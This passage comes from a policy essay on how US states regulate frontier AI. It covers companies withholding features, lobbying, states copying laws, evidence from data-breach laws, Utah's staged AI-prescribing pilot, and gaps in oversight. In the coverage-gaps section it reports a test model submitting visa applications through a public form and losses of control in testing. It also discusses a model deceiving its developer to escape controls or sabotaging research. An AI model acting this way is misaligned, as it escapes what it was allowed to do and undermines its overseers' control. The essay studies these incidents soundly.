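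Large penalties give companies a reason to withhold features from strict states. EFF notes that Facebook paid $650 million in Illinois over face recognition in photos, and that Meta later paid $1.4 billion in a similar Texas case. The Illinois payment is about $51 per state resident, which a camera company would have trouble earning from one feature.

Google has also withheld newer AI features from some states, which is the closest example of a frontier developer avoiding strict states. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reports that Google confirmed the restriction but didn't explain it. Ask Photos uses Google's Gemini models to search and edit a user's pictures. PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal* (2025) repeats one law professor's view that the cause was the two states' limits on storing and using face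 data. Engadget's *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* also gives state privacy laws as the reason Gemini's link to Google Photos is unavailable.

Google still offered the model itself. BGR's *One Of Google Photos' Best AI Features Is Missing* notes that people in both states could use Gemini and its image editor. The law in question protects privacy and doesn't address catastrophic risk.

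Google didn't really escape the rule either. Illinois wanted companies to stop scanning faces without consent, and Google's cameras don't recognise faces there. People in Illinois lose a convenient feature but get the privacy their legislature chose. The law does nothing for people in Ohio, where Google can still offer the feature. Facebook, by contrast, shut down its photo-tagging system worldwide in 2021.

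Companies with general chatbots can avoid many state laws on AI therapy without leaving the state or changing their products. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and Ash, an app sold as an AI therapist, began blocking users there, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Fortune (2025) reports that some other apps also blocked users in states with bans, while others changed nothing. But Newsday reports that many of these laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for therapy although companies don't market them for it. An unhappy teenager in Illinois may therefore lose access to a specialised app and turn to a general one, which may be no safer.

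### Data centres

Companies can't move data centres after building them, but they can choose where to build. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Companies will presumably look for towns where voters object less.

Moving a data center to another state does little to weaken frontier safety rules. Voters who opposed data centers mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which affect the area around the building. A developer that trains its model in North Dakota still has to follow California's frontier law.

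A state could try to use data centres to enforce safety rules, for instance by letting them operate only if they undergo yearly security inspections. If it announced this condition in advance, a company could build elsewhere. If it waited until the company had spent $10 billion on the building, the company would probably comply, but others would be wary of building there. A national government could require inspections at every data centre in the country, so companies could avoid them only by going abroad.

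### Would a frontier developer leave?

Frontier developers have had little reason to leave over SB 53 because it costs little to comply with, so the lack of departures is weak evidence of how they would react to a much stricter law. Companies also rarely explain why they don't offer a product in a particular place, as with Google's Ask Photos, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

Companies sometimes leave California over politics. In 2024, Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing a law on what schools must tell parents about children's gender identity. But his company xAI sued over California's law on training data, because moving would not have freed it from the law while it had customers in the state.

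California officials seem to have taken seriously the possibility that OpenAI would leave. When Attorney General Rob Bonta decided in October 2025 not to oppose the company's restructuring, he announced that he had secured its commitment to stay in the state. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it can't easily threaten to relocate. California presumably wanted to keep jobs and tax revenue as well as oversight.

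Europe provides the best evidence that a leading developer will withhold a model from a large market. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Llama was free to download, so Meta gave up less revenue than a company that sells subscriptions would have. Uncertainty also seems to have bothered Meta more than the known cost of any one rule. A US state with vague rules and large penalties might therefore lose models even if its rules turned out to be cheap to follow.

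Delaying a release is milder than leaving a state. If Massachusetts adopted its proposed reviews and they took a month, a developer could release a model in the other 49 states first. It would lose a month's profit from about 2% of Americans. The delay might frustrate Massachusetts's hospitals and software companies, which would wait for a better model while attackers elsewhere could already use it.

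A company's withdrawal from a strict state would be worse for frontier safety than for face recognition. If a company withholds a camera feature from Illinois, it stops scanning people there. But if it withholds a dangerous model from California, someone in Nevada can still use the model to attack a Californian power station. If the company also moved its staff out, California would have a weaker legal claim to regulate it. Californians would then face the risk without the model's benefits or any say over its safeguards.

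Developers can also weaken a state's oversight by moving only some employees. State employment laws usually protect people who work in the state, so a safety researcher transferred from San Francisco to Texas might lose SB 53's whistleblower protections, while the company would keep all its California customers.

### Asking for weaker rules

Lobbying usually makes more financial sense than leaving. The invented company would lose $1 billion by leaving the strict state and save at most $20 million in compliance costs. It could reasonably spend up to $20 million a year to defeat the rule, or more if it expected other states to copy it, and it could keep its customers whether it won or lost.

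A threat to leave can also be part of lobbying. In August 2024, OpenAI warned Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, in a letter that the bill could cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the argument made no sense, since the bill covered any company that did business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. Moving wouldn't free a company from the law, but a state can still lose jobs if founders dislike its politics, and a governor may worry about that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. His stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were, so it is hard to know whether the threat influenced him.

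Companies also try to shape the text of laws. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills introduced in early 2026 in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled an Oregon law but added protections for companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could let Google and Meta avoid the rules for some popular products. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, and the tightest limits allowed only the attorney general to enforce the law.

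Google publicly supported three of the bills but didn't answer when Transformer asked whether it had helped write them. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes a broader effort by technology companies to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption gives a company most of the benefit of leaving the state, while the state still appears to have acted.

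Some of the disputed wording can reasonably be defended. Hawaii's bill applied its disclosure rules for children only if the company knew, or was reasonably certain, that a user was a minor. Critics said this would let companies ignore obvious signs. But the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that even this rule could push companies to collect more personal data to check ages. That argument doesn't justify the exemption for chatbots inside other services, since a child can get the same harmful answer from them as from a standalone chatbot.

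Election spending is a more expensive way for AI companies to try to avoid strict state laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. This includes money from Anthropic, which has supported stricter state laws, so the total doesn't only measure spending in favor of weaker rules.

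The main group opposed to state regulation, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional race.

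Bores lost, which may make other state legislators more cautious about writing laws on frontier AI. But the winner, Micah Lasher, has endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future then reported no new donations for a quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. A group backed by Anthropic gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and was running for Congress.

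Leading the Future has supported preempting state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard. If Congress did this, developers would no longer be subject to California's frontier AI law, and they would not have to move employees or give up customers to avoid it.

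## Do states learn from one another's AI laws?

States copy one another's frontier AI laws, sometimes fixing mistakes, but so far they have had almost no results to learn from. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the state's first official summary of safety incidents isn't due until 2027. New York and Illinois wrote their laws before anyone could know whether California's worked.

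### Copying and learning

States can learn from one another's AI laws only if they have different laws, or adopt the same law at different times, so that there is something to compare. Someone must then measure what the laws did, and later legislators must act on the findings.

A state can copy another state's law without studying how it worked. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, reports that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typing errors. Legislators who had studied how the law worked would presumably have read it closely enough to correct them.

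States also copy one another's laws to compete. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of lotteries, which some states set up because their residents were buying tickets across the border. It adds that legislators may learn from a law's political success instead of its effects. A law that passed easily and made its sponsor popular is attractive to them even if nobody knows what it achieved.

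Still, states do sometimes imitate what works. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied how states changed their Children's Health Insurance Programs between 1998 and 2001. He paired each state with every other state in each year and tested what made one move towards the other's policy. He found strong evidence that states were more likely to imitate successful policies than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and more for legislatures than for agencies. States also tended to follow states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours.

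Health insurance suits this kind of learning because officials can count insured children every year. A law against AI catastrophes has no equivalent number.

### Why a state might wait

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, challenged the idea that federalism encourages experiments. A politician who tries an untested law risks losing office if it fails, while politicians in other states can wait and copy it if it succeeds. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, credit her with showing that states acting separately free-ride on one another's experiments and duplicate some of them. Strumpf says that in her model politicians instead gain by outperforming their neighbours, and that he added the free-riding himself.

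The logic is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a new law has a probability q of succeeding. Success is worth S a year to a state, and failure costs it F. The state tries the law for one year and keeps it for a second year only if it worked. Its expected gain from going first is

qS − (1 − q)F + qS

If q is 0.3, and S and F are both $10 million, the state expects to lose $4 million in the first year and gain $3 million in the second, for a net loss of $1 million. If nine other states would copy a success in the second year, each of them would expect to gain $3 million, so the experiment would be worth $26 million to the ten states together. But none of them will run it, because the state that goes first still expects to lose $1 million.

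A national government would count the benefit to all ten. Strumpf concludes that such a government will experiment more than separate states do if the states are similar or numerous, though separate states may do better when there are several policies to try. He assumes that a national government must apply one policy everywhere. Cai and Treisman reject that assumption, citing a 2003 survey that found well over 100 local pilot schemes in Britain within five years. In their model, national politicians may experiment too much, because they can win an election while imposing risky policies on districts whose votes they don't need.

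Frontier laws look especially prone to free-riding, since most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people in other states. Yet three states acted. Going first cost them fairly little, because developers bear most of the compliance costs and, in New York and Illinois, also help pay for supervision. Political ambition may have helped too. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the California and New York laws, both ran for Congress in 2026. Strumpf warns that ambition can also make politicians more cautious, depending on how voters judge them. It is hard to tell whether the states without frontier laws are free-riding, afraid of losing federal money, or simply not interested.

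### What each frontier law took from the last

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces how the American frontier AI bills changed up to June 2026. The table combines the paper's history of the drafts with the enacted texts.

| Provision | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
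|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | Dropped | No | No |
| Duties on companies that supply computing power | Yes | Dropped | No | No |
| Test of size besides computing power | Training cost of $100 million | Developer's revenue of $500 million | Training cost, later revenue | Revenue |
| Usual incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
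| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for some employees | In the first version, then dropped | Yes, for some employees |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Yes | Added, then dropped | In the first version, then dropped | Yes, from 2028 |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of these bills. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required companies to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

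In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and said it might have to act without Congress. But he wanted rules "based on empirical evidence and science", and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They thought the science of testing AI was too immature for policymakers to demand the sort of trials used in medicine. They relied instead on simulations, reasoning about how the technology might develop, and the history of other industries, such as consumer products and energy. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended more public information from developers, whistleblower protection, outside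 evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents, and it favoured policies that would generate better evidence for later decisions.

SB 53 became law three months later with most of these elements. In July, the month after the experts recommended outside evaluation, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. The enacted law only requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

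SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 in some ways but expanded on it in others. CSIS credits it with adding loss of control to the risks that American frontier bills cover. The final text also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

SB 53 did little to address Newsom's written objection. It still covers only the largest models and puts most duties only on large companies, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model is largely exempt. Legislators also dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have required the attorney general to propose a solution to the legislature if smaller developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Newsom may have accepted the narrow coverage because the duties had become much lighter. The experts had also advised him that thresholds were imperfect but often necessary.

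New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and it resembled SB 1047 more closely. It used the same computing and cost thresholds and would have forbidden developers to release models that posed too great a risk. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators added this provision because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost had impressed people. It suggests they probably removed the provision because they realised that developers could avoid the law by building small, powerful models in other ways.

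In amendments completed in March 2026, New York dropped the Act's restriction on releases but kept the 72-hour deadline. It adopted California's revenue threshold and casualty figure and, like California, included loss of control as a risk. It also created a specialised office, funded by developers, which partly revived the idea behind SB 1047's board.

Illinois combined California's and New York's laws. Its whistleblower rules match California's, while its deadline, charges to developers and fines match New York's. It also added the audit that both states had considered and abandoned.

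US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. CSIS finds that the draft's frontier rules have the same core as the state laws. The draft also includes independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would assess developers. CSIS describes Virginia and Connecticut as having enacted this model, but Virginia's law only ordered a study of it, so the two representatives were borrowing the idea from Virginia before the state had any experience of it.

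### Learning or lobbying?

CSIS compared nine sets of rules provision by provision. Six were state bills: the four in the table, plus proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that leading companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included a safety framework, at least partial publication of it, risk assessment and risk reduction. They differed much more on which models and harms to cover.

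CSIS concludes that the states are acting as laboratories. The most demanding versions of the bills failed, while modest versions that resembled what companies already did became law. CSIS also describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards SB 53 once California had settled on its text.

This finding is useful but rests on few cases. Of the six state bills, three had become law by July 2026, one had been vetoed and two were still pending. Much of the evidence therefore comes from provisions that legislators removed between drafts, and comparing texts doesn't show whether those provisions would have worked. CSIS also gives Illinois's usual incident deadline as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours.

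Lobbying explains the removals better than learning from results does. California and New York dropped their requirements for outside evaluations of frontier models before any state had enforced one, so legislators can't have been reacting to a failed trial. CSIS reports that industry fiercely opposed the provision in New York. The same few companies commented on all of these rules, and laws that mostly require what the companies already do are easier to pass.

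But lobbyists can be right, and states can learn from them. A company that says a deadline is unworkable may know more about its own systems than any legislator does. New York apparently dropped distillation for a sensible reason unrelated to protecting industry. The changes also made some rules stricter and others looser. If developers had got everything they wanted, New York probably wouldn't have kept a deadline five times shorter than California's, and Illinois wouldn't have required audits. Massachusetts's Senate passed an even stricter proposal in July 2026, after CSIS had finished its analysis.

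States have mostly learned from one another about politics and drafting. Legislators learned from SB 1047 which provisions a governor might reject, and from SB 53 that a governor would sign a lighter law. They could not learn from either bill how much any provision reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

The states' official studies of AI have not filled this gap. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of them had published reports. The reports emphasised benefits over risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague.

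### When researchers measured a state law

Better evidence exists about data-breach notification laws. These laws require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people affected, who can then watch their accounts or block new loans in their names. Having to admit a breach should also encourage companies to improve security. California's law was the first to take effect, in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

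Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used the different starting dates to estimate the laws' effect. They collected the identity thefts that victims in each of the 50 states reported to the Federal Trade Commission over 16 half-year periods, which gave them 800 observations. In simplified form, they estimated

log(thefts in state s at time t) = β × (1 if the state has a law, otherwise 0) + state effect + time effect + other factors + error

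The state effect allows for permanent differences, such as California having more theft than North Dakota. The time effect removes national trends. The other factors include unemployment, income and reports of other fraud. After these adjustments, β measures whether theft fell in states that adopted a law compared with states that hadn't adopted one yet.

The published estimate was a fall of about 6.1% in identity theft reports. An earlier version of the paper put it at 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%), which would mean roughly 13,600 fewer reports a year, from an average of about 239,000. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. The researchers also checked whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which could have distorted the comparison, and found no sign of it.

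The study has several limits. Many victims never report the crime, and a new law may prompt more of them to report it, which would hide some of the law's benefit. Most identity theft doesn't come from company breaches, so even a perfect law would have a limited effect on the total. A state's law can also protect people in other states. For example, a national retailer that improves its security because of California's law protects its customers in Alabama too, which makes California's law look less effective than it is.

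Later findings differ. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Data Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term. They suggest that inconsistent state standards may be part of the reason and that a federal law might do better. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined revenue at 302 stores of a retailer in the weeks around its disclosure of a breach and found no decline. If customers don't spend less after a breach, fear of losing business can't do much to improve security, though one retailer is weak evidence about companies in general.

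*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) may explain some of the disagreement. Kesari studied the laws' provisions separately, comparing each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend beforehand. Requiring companies to notify state regulators cut identity theft reports by about 10%, while the basic requirement to notify consumers cut them by only 3% to 5%. Requiring companies to disclose even low-risk breaches seemed to increase reports by about 5%.

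Kesari's results are an example of states serving as laboratories, because a single national law from the start would have left him nothing to compare. He therefore recommends that any federal breach law set a minimum that states can exceed. But the evidence arrived very late. Nearly every state had passed its law before the 2011 study appeared, and Kesari's study came two decades after California's law took effect. The laws spread because legislators thought they were a good idea. If frontier AI laws followed the same timetable, states would get their first good estimate around 2034.

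### Utah's staged trial

A state can get evidence faster by planning how to collect it. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Supervision of the system will loosen in stages (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

- **Patients 1 to 100:** a doctor approves every prescription.
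- **Patients 101 to 500:** a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
- **After patient 500:** doctors check a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should do little harm. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, which is less risky in one respect because a human had chosen the medicine.

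These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a system with that rate would make no serious mistakes in 100 patients about 5% of the time. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the same calculation. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 2,000 would probably pass both stages.

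The stages also don't show whether the AI prescribes better than a doctor would. To find out, Utah would need to compare the AI's patients with similar patients who saw doctors, ideally by assigning people to one or the other at random. Still, the pilot makes the company's freedom depend on its performance record, and other states could use that record if Utah published it.

Utah's method doesn't transfer directly to frontier models, because a state can limit an acne program to 100 patients but can't control how many hackers use a stolen model. A state could still introduce its own supervision in stages, for example by testing an audit procedure on one developer's records before requiring it of all developers.

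### What could be measured about frontier laws

Counting catastrophes won't show states whether an AI law works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and a law halves it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would be 82% without the law and 90% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the law had helped, although the law might have prevented an enormous disaster.

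Comparing states won't work well either. Researchers could compare identity theft victims under different laws because each victim lives in one state. But a frontier developer offers the same model in every state and follows California's law for all of them, so there is no comparison group of similar developers not covered by the law.

Researchers can still compare developers' conduct before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. CSIS cites three groups that grade AI companies' safety practices. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, reported in 2025 that only three of seven companies described substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism. If that number rose to six, SB 53 might have contributed, but so might European rules or the companies' own alarm at what their newer models can do.

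Incident reporting is easier to measure. OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the losses of control in testing that it acknowledged to California's attorney general. If officials asked every developer each year how many such incidents it had and how many it had made public, they could see whether companies were becoming more open. They could also compare the different deadlines by checking how often companies have to correct a 72-hour report. If most of these reports turned out to be wrong, that would support California's 15-day deadline.

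New York's office could go further by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the developers' confidential risk summaries. If it examined 10 of 40 and found serious omissions in three, it could estimate that roughly 12 of the 40 had them. That estimate would be very uncertain because the sample is small, but it would give officials a better basis for changing the law than the companies' own assurances.

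Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 has changed. Neither the official reports due from 2027 nor California's yearly review of the law's definitions has to assess whether the law makes developers safer. The private groups' grades come closest to such an assessment, but the graders see mostly what companies choose to publish, so a company could raise its grade by writing a better document without making its models safer.

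## Which frontier risks does no state cover?

No American state's frontier law stops a frontier developer from releasing a dangerous model if the developer publishes the right documents and keeps its own promises. Even those duties don't apply to some developers and models. A risk can go uncovered because no law requires anyone to deal with it (a gap in duty), because the officials who could act don't know about it (a gap in knowledge), or because they know but can't act (a gap in power). A single national regulator would probably have most of the same gaps in duty and power, while divided authority contributes more to the gaps in knowledge.

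### One model from training to misuse

Suppose a large San Francisco developer trains a frontier model, uses it internally, loses a copy to thieves, sells access to it and finally lets anyone download it. The table shows who could learn of a danger at each stage and what they could do. It includes the New York and Illinois duties that start in January 2027.

| Stage | United States | Germany | India | Nigeria |
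|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No duty to tell anyone | Developer must notify the EU's AI Office at 10^25 operations | No duty to tell anyone | No duty to tell anyone |
| Internal use | States receive risk summaries but can't inspect; White House demands incident reports | AI Office, if the developer will sell the model in the EU; doubtful otherwise | Computer emergency team, if the model breaks into Indian systems | Computer emergency team, if the model breaks into Nigerian systems |
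| Theft of weights | No report to states until someone is hurt; federal prosecutors can pursue thieves | AI Office, normally within 5 days | Computer emergency team within 6 hours, if the stolen copy was in India | Computer emergency team, if the stolen copy was in Nigeria |
| Public release | Public report; a state needs a court order to stop it; Washington has used export controls | AI Office can order withdrawal | Union can block the service | Federal government could tell networks to block it |
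| Open weights | Public report; nobody can recall copies | AI Office can order withdrawal, but copies remain | Union can block download sites, but copies remain | Same as India |
| Misuse in a state with no AI law | Police and prosecutors, afterwards | Land police, afterwards; AI Office can act on the model | State police, afterwards | Federal police, afterwards |
| Developer has no office in the country | Laws apply on paper | Developer must appoint a representative in the EU | Blocking | Blocking; the pending bill would cover foreign developers |

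A developer can begin training a frontier model without notifying any American government. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This gap therefore results from a president's decision rather than from federalism.

Internal use has already produced several incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Nobody was hurt, so California's rule on loss of control would apparently not have required a report. The next day, the White House told AI companies to disclose such incidents (Curi,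 Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It described this as an obligation but named no penalty for companies that fail to report.

A developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft to any of the three states until it leads to death or injury. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

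Open weights are the hardest case. Once a developer releases them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and no state or national government can recall the copies. All three state laws allow the developer to publish its risk report on the same day as the weights, so officials may first read about a danger when it is too late to contain it.

Existing laws partly cover misuse in a state without an AI law. If someone in Ohio uses the model to attack a hospital, Ohio's police can investigate under ordinary criminal law, and federal prosecutors can bring hacking charges. But Ohio has no right to see the confidential reports that developers send to California, which might have given the state advance warning of the attack.

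A developer with no office in a country can often ignore that country's fines. The government can still order networks to block the developer's service, as Nigeria did with Twitter for seven months from June 2021, but blocking does little to stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded. California would have similar trouble collecting a penalty from a company in Beijing. The federal government has more leverage because it can also restrict trade with the company.

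### Dangers outside the definitions

The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out any dangerous model that takes less computing to train. Suppose developers halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today would take 8 × 10^25 next year, which is below the threshold, and 10^25 in four years. Unless legislators lowered the threshold, a company could train an equally dangerous model next year without any duties under the three laws.

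The revenue threshold leaves out well-funded companies with little revenue. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but has almost no customers could train a frontier model without writing a safety framework.

Some harms also fall outside the laws. Deaths must come from a single incident to meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, so sixty people could separately use the same model to plan a murder, and the sixty deaths would not count. The European code also covers harmful manipulation of people's behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but the three state laws do not list it.

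All three states chose nearly the same definitions, so divided authority doesn't explain these gaps. The draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, uses the same computing threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would close some gaps by dropping the requirement of a single incident and by making developers report incidents that haven't yet caused harm. But it would open others, because developers with $50 million or less in revenue would have no frontier duties, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls would no longer count as a critical safety incident.

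If the federal and state laws applied together, officials would hear about both the stolen weights and the deceptive model. The draft would instead suspend the state laws for three years, and the federal law alone would cover less.

### What federal testers know

On 5 May 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The center is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

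NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's work as making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests, with a focus on dangers such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It lists several federal departments and the intelligence agencies as partners, but no state governments.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that added a second, more secretive review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets it out as follows:

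1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

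Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The review tests only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The testing centre might still identify the danger, but only if the developer had agreed to testing.

The order allows agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but it mentions states only as possible recipients of defensive tools, which may include covered models. California's emergency office could therefore receive a covered model to protect the state's networks without seeing the federal assessment of how dangerous that model is.

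Suppose the federal centre finds, before release, that a model can help a beginner make a nerve agent, and the developer adds a filter that blocks most such requests. Under SB 53, the developer must summarise its own risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. California would learn that federal experts had tested the model, but perhaps not what they had found or how often the filter failed. Bonta could demand the results from the developer, but the federal government might object, and officials without a security clearance could not see anything classified.

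The centre used to publish some of its findings, so states could read them. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd responded to reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its tests, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). However, NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that came out a week after the first reports. States may therefore know more about some Chinese models than about those that Californian companies build.

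The rules of the new review are also secret. The White House completed them in August but had not released them when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models they cover or who may read them.

Much of this gap comes from the division of oversight between federal and state governments. A single national regulator with the duties of both would have both the developer's confidential reports and the federal test results. Sharing this information between governments would also help. The Great American AI Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive safety reports, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

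But centralising authority wouldn't guarantee that the right officials knew enough. The federal government is itself divided, and Gizmodo relays a report that some officials thought the June order gave a new group work the testing centre was already doing. The centre has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for three years. Some secrecy is also sensible, because a detailed test report could show attackers which model to steal and what to do with it.

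### Who can stop a release

None of the three state laws lets an official halt the release of a model for being too dangerous. New York had planned to ban such releases but dropped the ban. New York and Illinois require companies to register, but a company can do so regardless of what its model can do.

An attorney general can still ask a judge for an order under general law, as California's and Florida's have done in their suits against OpenAI. But a popular model can reach millions of people on its first day, long before most judges would rule. The state would also need evidence of the danger, which it may not have.

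The federal government had no clear power to stop a release either. The June order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute, and that courts would have immediately blocked an attempt.

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration turned to export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic temporarily withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans. It released a newer version of Fable in November.

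OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls turned a voluntary review into a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank often opposes Trump, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also described the controls as effectively a licensing regime.

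So the federal gap in power is smaller than the statutes suggest. But export controls suit only some dangers, such as foreign hackers using a model. They fit poorly if the likely attacker is American or if the model is sabotaging its developer's own research. Tech Policy Press points out that no one outside the process knows when the 30-day review starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it ends. A president could also use this improvised power to punish a company he dislikes, or spare one he favours.

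A single national regulator would leave the gap open unless Congress gave it a clear power to act, and members have proposed bills for emergencies. A good reason not to give each state this power is that one state's order could in practice stop a release everywhere. But if the power were purely national, nobody else could act if the president chose not to.

China shows that a national regulator with power over AI releases may use it mainly for purposes other than preventing catastrophic risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers of many public chatbots there must register them and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, they must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values". The researchers find that the rules mainly address harmful content and security, and they recommend that China add tests for catastrophic risk.

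### Who pays and who benefits

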